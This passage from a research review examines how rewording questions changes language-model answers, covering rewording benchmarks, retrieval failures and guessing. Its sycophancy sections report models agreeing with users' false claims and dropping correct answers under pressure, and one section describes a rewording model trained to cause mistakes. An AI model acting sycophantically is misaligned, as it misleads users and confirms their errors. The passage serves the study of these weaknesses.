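| 1.7 | 23.1% | 17.7% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 19.0% | 10.9% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| 8 | 15.7% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 20.2% |
| 14 | 11.7% | 9.9% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| 32 | 13.7% | 9.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

Reasoning reduced the mismatch at every model size on TruthfulQA and on both sets of maths problems. On SimpleQA, it raised the mismatch in four of the six models. SimpleQA asks for obscure names and dates, and no Qwen-3 model got more than 5% of them right, so the models had little relevant knowledge to reason from. Reasoning mostly changed how often they declined to answer. The smallest model declined 90% of the questions without reasoning and 38% with it, and nearly all of its new answers were wrong. The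 14-billion-parameter model declined more often with reasoning, rising from 25% to 60%.

The gains on TruthfulQA may be somewhat smaller than they look. Faghih and colleagues kept only the questions on which their judge models agreed, which left 388 questions for the largest Qwen-3 model without reasoning and 275 with reasoning. If the judges disagreed most about vague answers, the smaller set may be easier to answer consistently.

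Larger models also varied less with wording in Choi's results. On general knowledge, the standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings averaged about 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.11 for the 70-billion version and 0.10 for the 405-billion version. The comparison is unfair to the smallest model, however, because Choi's benchmark consists only of questions on which that model had been unstable.

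### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić and colleagues reached a different conclusion about model size. They tested 23 models on MMLU, on SQuAD, where the model reads a passage containing the answer, and on AMEGA, a set of medical cases that call for free-form answers. When synonyms replaced the original words, larger models' scores tended to drop less on SQuAD and AMEGA. On MMLU, larger models tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and the drop.

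Much of the MMLU correlation is probably a floor effect. Most MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25%. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions and lost 0.9 points, and it could hardly have lost more. GPT-OSS-120b scored 86.1% and lost 9.7 points. Every model that started above 50%, from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen3-235B, lost roughly 10 to 15% of its original score. By this measure, larger models were not clearly more or less robust.

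This even loss again suggests that the rewriting damaged some questions for every model, probably including the one about Maslow's hierarchy of needs. The models' ranking on MMLU also barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the scores before and after rewriting. Changes of sentence structure that kept the same vocabulary, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, lowered scores by only 1.64 points on average. That is probably the better estimate of the effect of neutral rewording on MMLU scores, and it is close to the 0.9 and 2.6 points that GPT-4.1 lost on the two factual benchmarks in Faghih and colleagues' study.

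Both figures from Kostić and colleagues compare total scores, so neither is a flip rate. A model that lost 1.6 points could have changed its answer on 2% of the questions or on 20%.

### Rewordings trained to cause mistakes

Yu and colleagues tested how badly a model can do when rewordings are chosen to make it answer wrongly. They began with about 7,000 questions that Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly. In the first stage of training, they rewarded their rewording model, Hallucination-R1, for keeping the meaning and varying the language. In the second stage, its rewordings also had to make Qwen2.5-3B answer wrongly. They then tested the rewordings on other models, using only questions that each model had first answered correctly.

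The table shows results for the larger of the two rewording models. The first figure in each cell is the share of questions that failed with a single rewording, and the second is the share that failed with at least one of five rewordings.

| Model answering | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.9% / 26.0% | 8.3% / 17.6% | 6.2% / 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% / 51.4% | 46.3% / 60.8% | 41.7% / 54.2% |
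| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% / 50.3% | 49.8% / 65.4% | 41.9% / 55.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% / 71.1% | 36.5% / 80.9% | 55.1% / 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% / 86.7% | 37.6% / 82.2% | 48.0% / 87.0% |

GPT-5's failure rate under five rewordings ranged from 12 to 26% when results from the smaller rewording model are included. Every model with 32 billion parameters or fewer failed on more than 70% of its questions when the larger rewording model wrote the rewordings. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did about as badly as DeepSeek-V3, so reasoning alone doesn't explain GPT-5's lower failure rate.

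These worst-case figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer. A question counts as failed if any of five attempts causes a mistake, whereas a user normally asks once. Even the single-rewording figure comes from a system that learned to cause mistakes and was instructed to use "confusing stylistic patterns". The test also includes only questions the model first answered correctly, so the score can only go down, and a question the model got right by luck can count as a failure when it is asked again.

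The instructions given to a rewording model may matter more than its training. Yu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training for the task, the same instructions as their trained model. Its rewordings made Qwen2.5-7B fail on 50.8% of TruthfulQA questions at the first attempt, compared with 45.5% for the trained model. With the more ordinary rewordings of Faghih and colleagues, the same Qwen model lost 16.4% of its right answers on that benchmark. The two studies count failures differently, since Faghih and colleagues use the majority answer, but the gap is large enough to suggest that confusing phrasing causes many of the failures.

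Failures also cluster on particular questions. If each rewording had independently had a 9.9% chance of making GPT-5 fail on SimpleQuestions, about 41% of the questions would have failed at least once in five attempts, but only 26% did. DeepSeek-V3's failures clustered more strongly. It failed on 40% of single rewordings, but only 51% of questions failed at least once in five, so a question that failed at all seems to have failed in about three wordings out of four. Oddly, the original right answer was the exception for those questions. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, and others may reflect a problem with grading. On PopQA, Yu and colleagues marked answers by exact match, which Hua and colleagues have shown can make a difference in format look like a mistake.

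### Newer models

Tests of wording lag behind model releases, and none of these studies covers a model released in late 2026. In one of the more recent studies, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked about each fact once in language close to the source and once in a more natural phrasing. They found no significant difference in performance between the two phrasings in 104 statistical comparisons, which covered every model with and without reasoning.

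The results of Faghih and colleagues would predict this, though it may seem to contradict them. Calderon and colleagues compared overall performance under each phrasing, which misses changes in individual answers that cancel out. Their result is good evidence that current models don't need a question to copy Wikipedia's wording, but it doesn't show how many individual answers changed.

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (October 2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8 to 23% of the answers but caused no detectable change in accuracy for any system, so the accuracy scores alone would have hidden the changes. The systems are specialised or relatively small, and the questions are about a picture rather than a remembered fact. However, one of the systems, SlideChat, scored about as well when the researchers removed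 the picture, which suggests that it was relying heavily on the text of the question.

### Three explanations of a flip

Suppose a model answers that vitamin C doesn't prevent colds under one neutral wording and that it does under another. It may have learned what the trials found but failed to retrieve it the second time. It may have no reliable information and be guessing. Or it may have misread the second question, perhaps as a question about treatment. A remedy for one of these faults may do nothing for another, since help with retrieval is no use to a model that never learned the fact.

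The explanations predict different results in further tests.

| Test | Stored but not retrieved | Guessing | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample the failed wording many times | The right answer turns up repeatedly | Answers scatter | The same wrong answer keeps coming back |
| Offer the right answer among several options | The model usually picks it | The model does little better than chance | The model may still answer the wrong question |
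| Let the model reason first | Often helps | Rarely helps | Helps if the model restates the question correctly |
| Ask about closely related facts | Usually right | Often wrong | Usually right |
| Look at the wrong answer | A plausible rival | A plausible rival, which varies | Often the right answer to another question |

A single row cannot show whether a model guessed or misread the question. A model that guesses by a fixed habit, such as always naming the most famous candidate, would give the same wrong answer every time, and so would a model that had misread the question.

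### Facts that a model has but doesn't produce

Calderon and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that current models store far more facts than they can recall. To test storage, they showed a model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question placed there. To count as knowing the fact, the model then had to answer four questions about it without the passage. Two asked for the item that comes second in the source text, and two asked for the item that comes first. For example, a model might correctly answer that Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the famous band that played its first concert there.

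By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro could recall 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited, though it had stored nearly all of both (99.5% and 94.5%). Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for nearly every model, but not when they were multiple-choice, so the models could recognise answers they couldn't produce.

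Reasoning narrowed the gap by recovering 40 to 65% of the facts that the reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly. It recovered no more than 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. The questions don't require several steps of logic, so reasoning probably helps a model find what it has already learned. The test of storage may count some facts as stored when they weren't, since a passage of about 100 words could contain clues that let a model work out the answer. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude answers that a model could guess, but a strong model may guess better than they expected.

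In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) traced many of these failures to the first token of the answer. They gave 16 open models, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's mistakes. A random first token made every model less accurate, and a plausible but wrong one also lowered accuracy in tests on Llama-3.1.

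The hint gives away part of the answer, so a model might simply complete it, as a person who has never learned the capital of Australia might say "Canberra" after hearing "Can". To test this, Sok and colleagues compared right openings with wrong ones that suited the same type of answer and that the model had given equal probability. The models continued the right openings with more confidence, which is hard to explain if they contained no information about the answer. For most of the mistakes that the hint corrected, at least some samples of the model's own reasoning also avoided the mistake without a hint.

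The hint worked on about two-thirds of mistakes when the right token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and on fewer than a third when that token ranked below the top thousand. This suggests how a small change of wording could flip an answer. If "No" and "Yes" are almost equally likely to open a reply about vitamin C, a slight shift in their probabilities can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply will follow from it. Sok and colleagues didn't reword their questions, so this is an inference.

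Gekhman and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Sok and colleagues, found knowledge that is hidden even more deeply. Some models score a right answer above the wrong ones but fail to produce it even when researchers sample a great many replies. Facts like these would never show up as flips, because a model would get the question wrong in every wording and a consistency test would count it as stable.

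A model may be better able to use a fact if its training data stated that fact in several wordings. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on biographies of invented people. Models trained on only one wording of each biography could memorise the text but mostly failed to answer questions about it, while models trained on several wordings did much better. Real training data contains popular facts in many wordings and obscure facts in few, which would help to explain why Calderon and colleagues found rare facts much harder for models to recall.

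### Guessing, and people without opinions

Faghih and colleagues favour the view that models have the knowledge but retrieve it inconsistently, mainly because a model that fails on the original wording often succeeds on another. As with any-wording accuracy in general, some of those successes are chance hits. Their figures for lost answers give a rough way to limit how many. Let *g* be the share of a model's right answers that were lucky guesses, and *c* the chance that a lucky guess is still right after rewording. The share of right answers lost must be at least *g*(1 − *c*), so

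$$g \leq \frac{\text{share lost}}{1-c}$$

GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of its right answers on SimpleQA when the questions were reworded. If the chance that a lucky guess survives rewording, *c*, is one in ten, no more than about 13% of its right answers were lucky. Qwen-3 1.7B got only 11 of 1,026 questions right and lost 8 of those, a pattern consistent with lucky guessing. The limit depends heavily on *c*, because a model that always named the most famous candidate would often keep a lucky answer through every rewording.

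The guessing explanation resembles Philip Converse's account of people with no real opinion, whose answers change from one interview to the next even when the question doesn't. Deterministic decoding hides this sign of guessing in a model, because the same text normally produces the same guess. Rewording the question can produce a different guess, which looks like sensitivity to wording. Sampling several answers to each wording can distinguish guessing from actual sensitivity to wording.

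Models can decline to answer, just as a person without an opinion can say "don't know". Qwen-3 1.7B was right in at least one wording on only 2.4% of SimpleQA questions, so most of its conflicts must have come from declining in some wordings and guessing wrongly in others. The model probably had no stored fact to retrieve, and the wording affected whether it guessed.

The line between guessing and failed retrieval may not be sharp. Zaller and Feldman argued that most people have conflicting reasons in mind rather than none. Similarly, a model can assign substantial probability to both a right answer and a wrong one, and it would be strange to call this either full knowledge or ignorance.

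Steady answers don't rule out shallow knowledge either. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly in 30 samples out of 30. When they added misleading material, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. They then asked whether a model holds on better to a fact when it also knows the facts around it. For a question about who held a post in an international mathematics organisation, for example, the related facts might concern the rest of that person's career. Their score combines how often the model gets the target question right with how often it gets each of *m* related questions right:

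$$S = p_{\text{target}} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

Among questions with perfectly steady answers, Xu and colleagues compared the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. When another agent interfered, Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 16.0 points on the high-scoring questions and 25.7 points on the low-scoring ones, and the three other models showed similar gaps. Well-connected facts seem more resistant to interference, but they are also likely to be more familiar. The tests used misleading context rather than neutral rewording, so they don't show whether knowing the related facts also protects an answer from a change of synonym.

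### Misread questions

Misreading is easiest to establish when a model doesn't need to recall facts. SQuAD supplies the answer in a passage, yet the 23 models that Kostić and colleagues tested lost an average of 3.4 points from synonyms and 2.7 from changes to sentence structure. The score measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer. Misreading explains these losses more easily than failed recall does, although the rewording also changed the passages and may have made some of them unclear. GSM8K problems also contain the information needed to solve them, so if rewording a problem changes the model's answer, the cause is probably misreading, an arithmetic mistake or a faulty rewording.

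Wrong answers can also show that a model misread the question. In one of Yu and colleagues' cases, the right answer was "Greek", but Qwen2.5-3B answered "English" to one rewording and "film" to another. English is a language, so the model could have understood the question and chosen the wrong one. The answer "film" suggests that it misunderstood what kind of answer was needed.

Yu and colleagues examined the model's internal computation for these two rewordings. Its later stages increasingly favoured "Greek" with the original question but shifted toward the wrong answer with each rewording. This shows where the preference changed but not why, since the model would favour the wrong token whether it misread the question or failed to retrieve the answer.

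Difficult grammar doesn't account for most of the failures in that study. The rewordings that caused mistakes tended to be only slightly longer than the harmless ones, with slightly more deeply nested clauses. Double negatives and odd word order may still explain particular cases, as they did for the people who misunderstood Roper's question about the Holocaust. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms did more harm than changing sentence structure, which also suggests that grammar isn't the main problem. That result is consistent with the other explanations, because a replaced word might have been a cue the model needed for retrieval or a technical term that gave the question its meaning.

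The best explanation probably depends on the model and the question. Guessing fits small models on SimpleQA, because they know almost none of the answers and reasoning hardly raises their accuracy. Failed retrieval is more likely when a frontier model is asked about something in Wikipedia, because it has stored nearly all of those facts and reasoning helps it recall many that it otherwise misses. Misreading is a serious possibility for Hallucination-R1's deliberately confusing questions. These are inferences from separate experiments. None of the studies retested the questions on which a model had flipped by sampling each wording repeatedly, offering the right answer among several options, and asking about related facts. Those tests would show how many flips come from guessing, failed retrieval, or misreading.

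## When the wording leans toward an answer

A neutral rewording can turn a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so the changes largely cancel out in a model's average score. Wording that leans toward an answer pushes responses in one direction. A shift toward what the user seems to believe or want is called sycophancy. If someone asks whether vitamin C prevents colds and adds "I'm sure it does", and the model agrees, that person becomes more confident in a false belief they already held.

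Wording can lean in at least four ways:

- A yes/no form names only one of the possible answers. "Does taking vitamin C regularly prevent colds?" leaves out the alternative, that it makes no difference.
- An agreement-seeking phrase, such as "right?", asks for confirmation.
- A stated belief, such as "I'm sure it does", tells the model what the user thinks.
- A false presupposition builds the mistake into the question, as the "how much" wording does.

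The yes/no form has served as the neutral wording so far because it doesn't reveal what the asker expects. But people are more likely to accept a claim when a survey offers no alternative, a tendency called acquiescence, so even this form needs to be tested.

### The yes/no form

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models 7,595 classification questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question came in five forms. The neutral form offered two labels, such as "Valid" or "Void" for a contract clause. The others were a plain yes/no question and versions that began "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" and "Do you disagree". The table gives the share of English replies that accepted the first label, calculated from Braun's counts. In the last column, "Do you disagree", answering "no" means accepting that label.

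| Model | Two labels | Yes/no | "Do you agree" | "Do you disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

The yes/no form lowered acceptance in all five models, the opposite of its effect on people in surveys. Braun concludes that models have a bias in English toward the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement, and finds no clear pattern in German or Polish.

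The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. Braun compares the "no" replies in the "disagree" form with the rejections in the two-label form, although a "no" in the "disagree" form means acceptance. A preference for the word "no" should therefore have made acceptance higher in the last column than in the first, but it was lower for every model.

A better test compares the "agree" and "disagree" forms with each other. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of them, so its shares of "yes" on the two forms should add up to 100%. The total is between 120% and 130% for the four open models and 98% for GPT-4o. The four open models therefore answered "yes" to both forms more often than "no" to both, which looks like ordinary acquiescence. In Polish the total exceeds 100% for all five models, but in German for only two.

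The drop from two labels to yes/no may be due to the labels themselves. In several tasks the second label was just "Other", which a model might avoid when the alternative is something specific like "Definition". The two-label form also wasn't always more accurate. Given two labels for clauses that limit liability, Llama-3.1-8B chose "Cap" for nearly every clause and was right half the time. The yes/no form raised its accuracy to 80%.

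An apparent bias toward "yes" or "no" may come from the order of the answers. Braun's instructions always listed "No" last, so a model that favours the last option would appear to favour "No". *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about moral dilemmas, where the bias had looked like a shift in moral judgment.

Opposites and negations seem to cause more trouble than the yes/no form itself. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, changed yes/no questions by substituting synonyms, substituting antonyms, adding an agreement-seeking expression, or adding a stronger one. Models were particularly vulnerable to antonyms. An antonym reverses the correct reply, as a negation does, so a model contradicts itself if it calls vitamin C both "effective"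 and "ineffective" at preventing colds.

*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether models can judge if the ordinary meaning of a legal term covers a particular case. Adding a negation to an agreement question changed the share of "covered" judgments by 44 percentage points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model and by 46 in the version trained to follow instructions, so fine-tuning had evidently not removed the problem. Takayama and colleagues also found some of these tendencies in models that had only been pretrained. In an earlier version of their work, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (2025), a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the inconsistency.

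### Agreement-seeking phrases

Many of the models that Takayama and colleagues tested became more likely to answer "yes" when a question contained an agreement-seeking expression. Results from the newest models complicate this finding. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. The models had to reply "yes" or "no", and Parikh asked about both options for each decision so that a model's preference for one option would cancel out. The table shows the average share of "yes" replies.

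| How the question presented the choice | Neutral question | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?", with no rival named | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same question, with both names listed | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

On average, adding "right?" made models less likely to agree. With the first wording, the effect reversed over time in five of six model families. It went from +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

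Parikh also tried "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" This raised agreement by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with the neutral form, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user wrote "right?" and 48 points more often when the user claimed to have settled on the name, although both sentences reveal the same preference. The newer models seem to resist a particular phrase rather than pressure in general, so a test that used only "right?" would make them look more resistant than they are.

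The preference for "maybe?" is harder to interpret. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" could mean "might Luna be better?", and a model can sensibly say yes for both names. With Parikh's third wording, which reduces this ambiguity, the gap between "maybe?" and "right?" shrank from 27 to 21 points.

The choice of neutral question also affects the result. When the question named one option, GPT-3.5 Turbo already agreed 91% of the time, which left little room for an increase, and "right?" added only 4 points. When the question listed both options, the model agreed 56% of the time and "right?" added 29 points. Anyone who subtracts a neutral score from a leaning one should therefore report both scores. A "no" in this test could also be a refusal to rank two cat names. And because none of the decisions has a correct answer, the figures don't show how often "right?" would lead a model to give a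 wrong answer about vitamin C.

### Telling a model instead of asking it

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began with 40 yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They rewrote each question as ten non-questions. These were plain statements, beliefs and convictions, each in an affirmative and a negative version, with the beliefs and convictions attributed to either "I" or "the user". For example, "Is pineapple an acceptable topping on pizza in Italian cuisine?" became "I am convinced that pineapple is not an acceptable topping" in one version. Varying several features at once in this factorial design lets researchers separate the effect of each.

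GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then rated every reply from 0 to 3 on each of five habits, including excessive agreement, flattery and avoiding disagreement, for a maximum score of 15.

Questions scored close to zero, and non-questions scored 24 percentage points higher on the sycophancy scale. Beliefs drew more sycophancy than plain statements, and convictions drew slightly more than beliefs. On the statistical model's scale, the increase from statement to belief (0.86) was about eight times the increase from belief to conviction (0.10). Writing "I" instead of "the user" had a smaller effect. GPT-4o was the most sycophantic of the three models and GPT-5 the least. Scores were generally low, with a median of 1 out of 15, and the two judges differed in severity almost as much as the most and least sycophantic models differed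 in their scores.

Dubois and colleagues then tested a remedy: turning the user's statement into a question before answering it. Either the same model did both steps or a separate model wrote the question. For comparison, they instructed a model to respond "without being sycophantic". Their estimates imply that this instruction cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 46%, rephrasing by the same model by about 62%, and rephrasing by a separate model by about 81%. Using a separate model probably worked best because the answering model never received the user's stated belief. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only a little, and less than the instruction did.

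Part of the gap between questions and statements comes from the scoring. A model can't agree excessively with someone who hasn't taken a position, so judges have less to penalise when the user asks a question. The rephrasing also wasn't always neutral. "Probiotics do not meaningfully reduce IBS symptoms for most people" became "Do probiotics not meaningfully reduce IBS symptoms for most people?", which still leans toward the original claim.

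More importantly for factual answers, the items were matters of judgment. The instructions for writing the questions required that there "should not be a single correct answer". The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for general readers, lists prompts with a factually correct answer as future work. The experiment therefore shows that asking produces a less flattering and less deferential reply than telling, but not that the reply is more accurate.

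### Stated beliefs about facts

Two studies from October 2026 fill much of this gap. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 questions with short, checkable answers. They asked each question first alone and then with a correct or incorrect answer from the user, phrased in 21 ways. Every model was most accurate when the user suggested the right answer and least accurate when the user suggested a wrong one.

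Larger models were less likely to abandon a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one. But when a model had answered the plain question wrongly and the user then suggested a wrong answer, size made no consistent difference to whether the model found the right one.

As with matters of judgment, a confident user had more influence than a hesitant one. But it made little difference whether the user claimed expertise, promised to evaluate the reply or asked the model not to disappoint; accuracy varied by at most 2 percentage points among the versions of each. Seo and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found larger effects of authority and pressure partly because their questions were open to dispute.

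The phrase "we think" had the largest effect. When it introduced a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 29 points to 28%. The next strongest phrasing, which credited the answer to an unnamed expert, lowered accuracy by 16 points. The 29-point drop is hard to accept as a measure of sycophancy because the full prompt was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", and the literal answer to that is X. That wording changes the question, so the 16-point drop is a better guide to how much a stated claim can influence these models.

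Wrong suggestions can also change the answers of newer commercial models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, and two Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option. All four models sometimes switched answers, and did so much more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's own belief. When the user and such a source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's.

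Shapira and colleagues argue that the usual account of sycophancy, in which a model seeks the user's approval, overemphasises the user. They think a model revises its answer in response to whatever its input contains, which is often useful, and that sycophancy occurs when it gives an unsupported assertion too much weight. To test this, they told models either that the user would see the reply or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect on the answers in both cases.

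This is good evidence against the idea that models flatter only when the user is watching. It is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from. If training rewarded agreement often enough, models could keep agreeing even when no user is watching. An unsupported claim still had somewhat more effect when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

A model that holds firm against users' claims may also reject useful corrections. In a further test, half the questions were ones the model had got wrong, and the added claim supported the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the well-supported claims, including the corrections. System prompts that warned only against deferring to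 the user also made models defer less to reliable sources.

### False presuppositions and borrowed evidence

A user who states a belief still leaves the question open, but when the question itself assumes something false, a model that answers without correcting the assumption will confirm the mistake.

Much of the evidence comes from health questions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) describes a 2024 study that varied how strongly health queries presupposed a claim. The stronger the presupposition, the more often models agreed with the claim, even when it was false. Other studies found similar results in health and politics. Even models trained to detect false presuppositions had difficulty detecting them reliably.

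Models differ widely in how often they make up answers to questions with a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's device with 110 such questions, and it made up an answer to 69.1% of them. The gaps the paper reports imply rates of about 26%, 13% and 7% for comparable Gemma, Llama and Ministral models. The on-device model failed to detect flawed questions. It wasn't simply unable to decline or unusually cautious, since it wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions.

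Users can also offer evidence, such as a sentence copied from a website about vitamin C. Experiments by Shapira and colleagues suggest that this can be more persuasive than a bare opinion. The models were particularly likely to adopt a wrong answer when a lookup tool returned it to them, and most moved nearly as much when a user merely reported that the tool had returned it. Responding to good evidence is reasonable, but a model that can't inspect the source has to rely on the user's report, and the user may have misread the page or chosen it because it supported their view.

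Challenging every assumption would cause a different kind of error. Most presuppositions in ordinary questions are presumably true, and someone who asks how much vitamin C an orange contains doesn't need a discussion of whether oranges contain any. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues that weak checking of presuppositions worsens performance on general questions, and therefore labels questions with true presuppositions as well as those with false ones in Cancer-Myth, a set of questions about cancer. A benchmark with only false premises would reward a model for objecting to everything.

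### Whether people are any steadier

Wording that leans toward an answer sways people too, as the experiments with "smashed" and "how short" showed, so models might simply have learned a similar weakness from human writing. An early study, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found little support for this. The researchers gave nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation pairs of survey questions based on five known human biases, including acquiescence and the difference between "forbid" and "allow". They also tested three changes that don't affect people's answers, such as typing errors.

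No model matched the human pattern on all five biases, and every model reacted to some of the harmless changes. Models trained with human feedback were generally less sensitive than their base versions to the wordings that sway people, but more sensitive to typing errors. Braun objects that the acquiescence questions began with phrases like "Wouldn't you agree", which can make the meaning of "yes" unclear. This ambiguity could have hidden a real bias, but it doesn't explain the reaction to typing errors.

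Tjuatja and colleagues compared the models with published findings about people. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and models the same changes to the instructions. Five models classified texts by offensiveness, politeness, irony and emotion under dozens of versions of the instructions, with 100 replies to each version of each item. People recruited online did the offensiveness and emotion tasks under ten versions of the instructions, and ten people judged each item in each version.

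People and models both gave different answers when the researchers replaced the labels, for example with synonyms or a finer scale. Adding "or" before the last label had little effect on either group. The models' answers changed more than people's when the labels appeared in a different order or contained typing errors. On the offensiveness task, reversing the order changed Mixtral's answers more than any replacement of the labels did.

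The contrast between people and models is not clear-cut. Reversing the labels also had a statistically significant effect on people's answers in the offensiveness task, as did one misspelled label in the emotion task. An instruction to be careful significantly changed people's emotion ratings but had little effect on the models. On average, people's answers were a distance of 0.32 from those given under the original instructions, compared with 0.22 for models. Much of the distance for people is probably noise from having only ten people per item, because even changes with no significant effect produced distances of around 0.3.

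These tasks are subjective, and most of the changes involved labels rather than leaning questions. The results support only the limited conclusion that people's answers are not perfectly consistent, but that some changes most people would ignore can still alter a model's answers. No experiment here compares people and models on the same leaning questions about facts, so it is uncertain which a phrase like "I'm sure it does" would mislead more.

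### Why averaging leaves the lean in place

Asking a question in several ways and taking the most common answer can reduce errors caused by neutral differences in wording. It doesn't remove sycophancy, because a rewording that keeps the meaning also keeps the user's belief. For example, "I'm certain it does" and "I have no doubt that it does" both lean toward yes.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a neutral question with probability *p*, that each rewording *w* shifts the probability by a small amount *e*, up or down, and that a stated belief shifts it by ℓ. The average over *k* rewordings of the leaning question is

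$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{w=1}^{k}(p + e_w + \ell) = p + \ell + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{w=1}^{k}e_w$$

The last term shrinks toward zero as the number of rewordings grows, but ℓ stays the same size. In the grid of questions and wordings, neutral rewording mostly produces an interaction between the two. A lean toward a wrong answer acts more like an effect of the wording itself, which lowers the score across many questions.

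Averaging can even make matters worse, because a majority vote makes the more likely answer even more likely. Suppose a model correctly answers "no" about vitamin C 80% of the time when the question is neutral, but 45% of the time when the user is sure that vitamin C works. If the replies to five rewordings are independent, taking the majority raises the 80% to about 94% and lowers the 45% to about 41%.

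The effect of a leading wording can cancel out when answers are averaged over that wording and its opposite. Parikh tested both options of every decision for this reason, and a factual test can pair "I'm sure it does" with "I'm sure it doesn't". The average gives a fair estimate of what the model would say without pressure, but a real user supplies only one side.

Averaging over users can also hide the problem. If a model is right 90% of the time for people who believe the truth and 50% of the time for people who believe a falsehood, and the two groups are equally large, its overall accuracy is 70%. A model that ignored users' beliefs and was right 70% of the time for everyone would get the same score, but it would be more useful to the people who are mistaken. A test of wording that leans toward an answer therefore has to report accuracy separately for users who suggest the right answer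 and users who suggest a wrong one.

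## Training models to give the same answer

Ordinary training doesn't check whether a model's answers contradict each other. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a reference reply to each prompt, and reinforcement learning rewards each reply separately. If a model tells one user that vitamin C doesn't prevent colds and tells another that it does, neither method compares the two replies. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces several persistent faults of language models to this lack of comparison, including sycophancy and sensitivity to wording.

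Pres and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the argument. A model that learned to give the true answer to every question, however it was worded, would be consistent without any special training. But developers don't have a correct answer for every question. Training for consistency doesn't require one, because it only compares the model's replies with each other. That is its main attraction and also its main danger, since two replies can match and both be wrong.

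### Adding a term for consistency

Pres and colleagues propose to keep the ordinary training objective and add a second term, with a weight λ:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\right]$$

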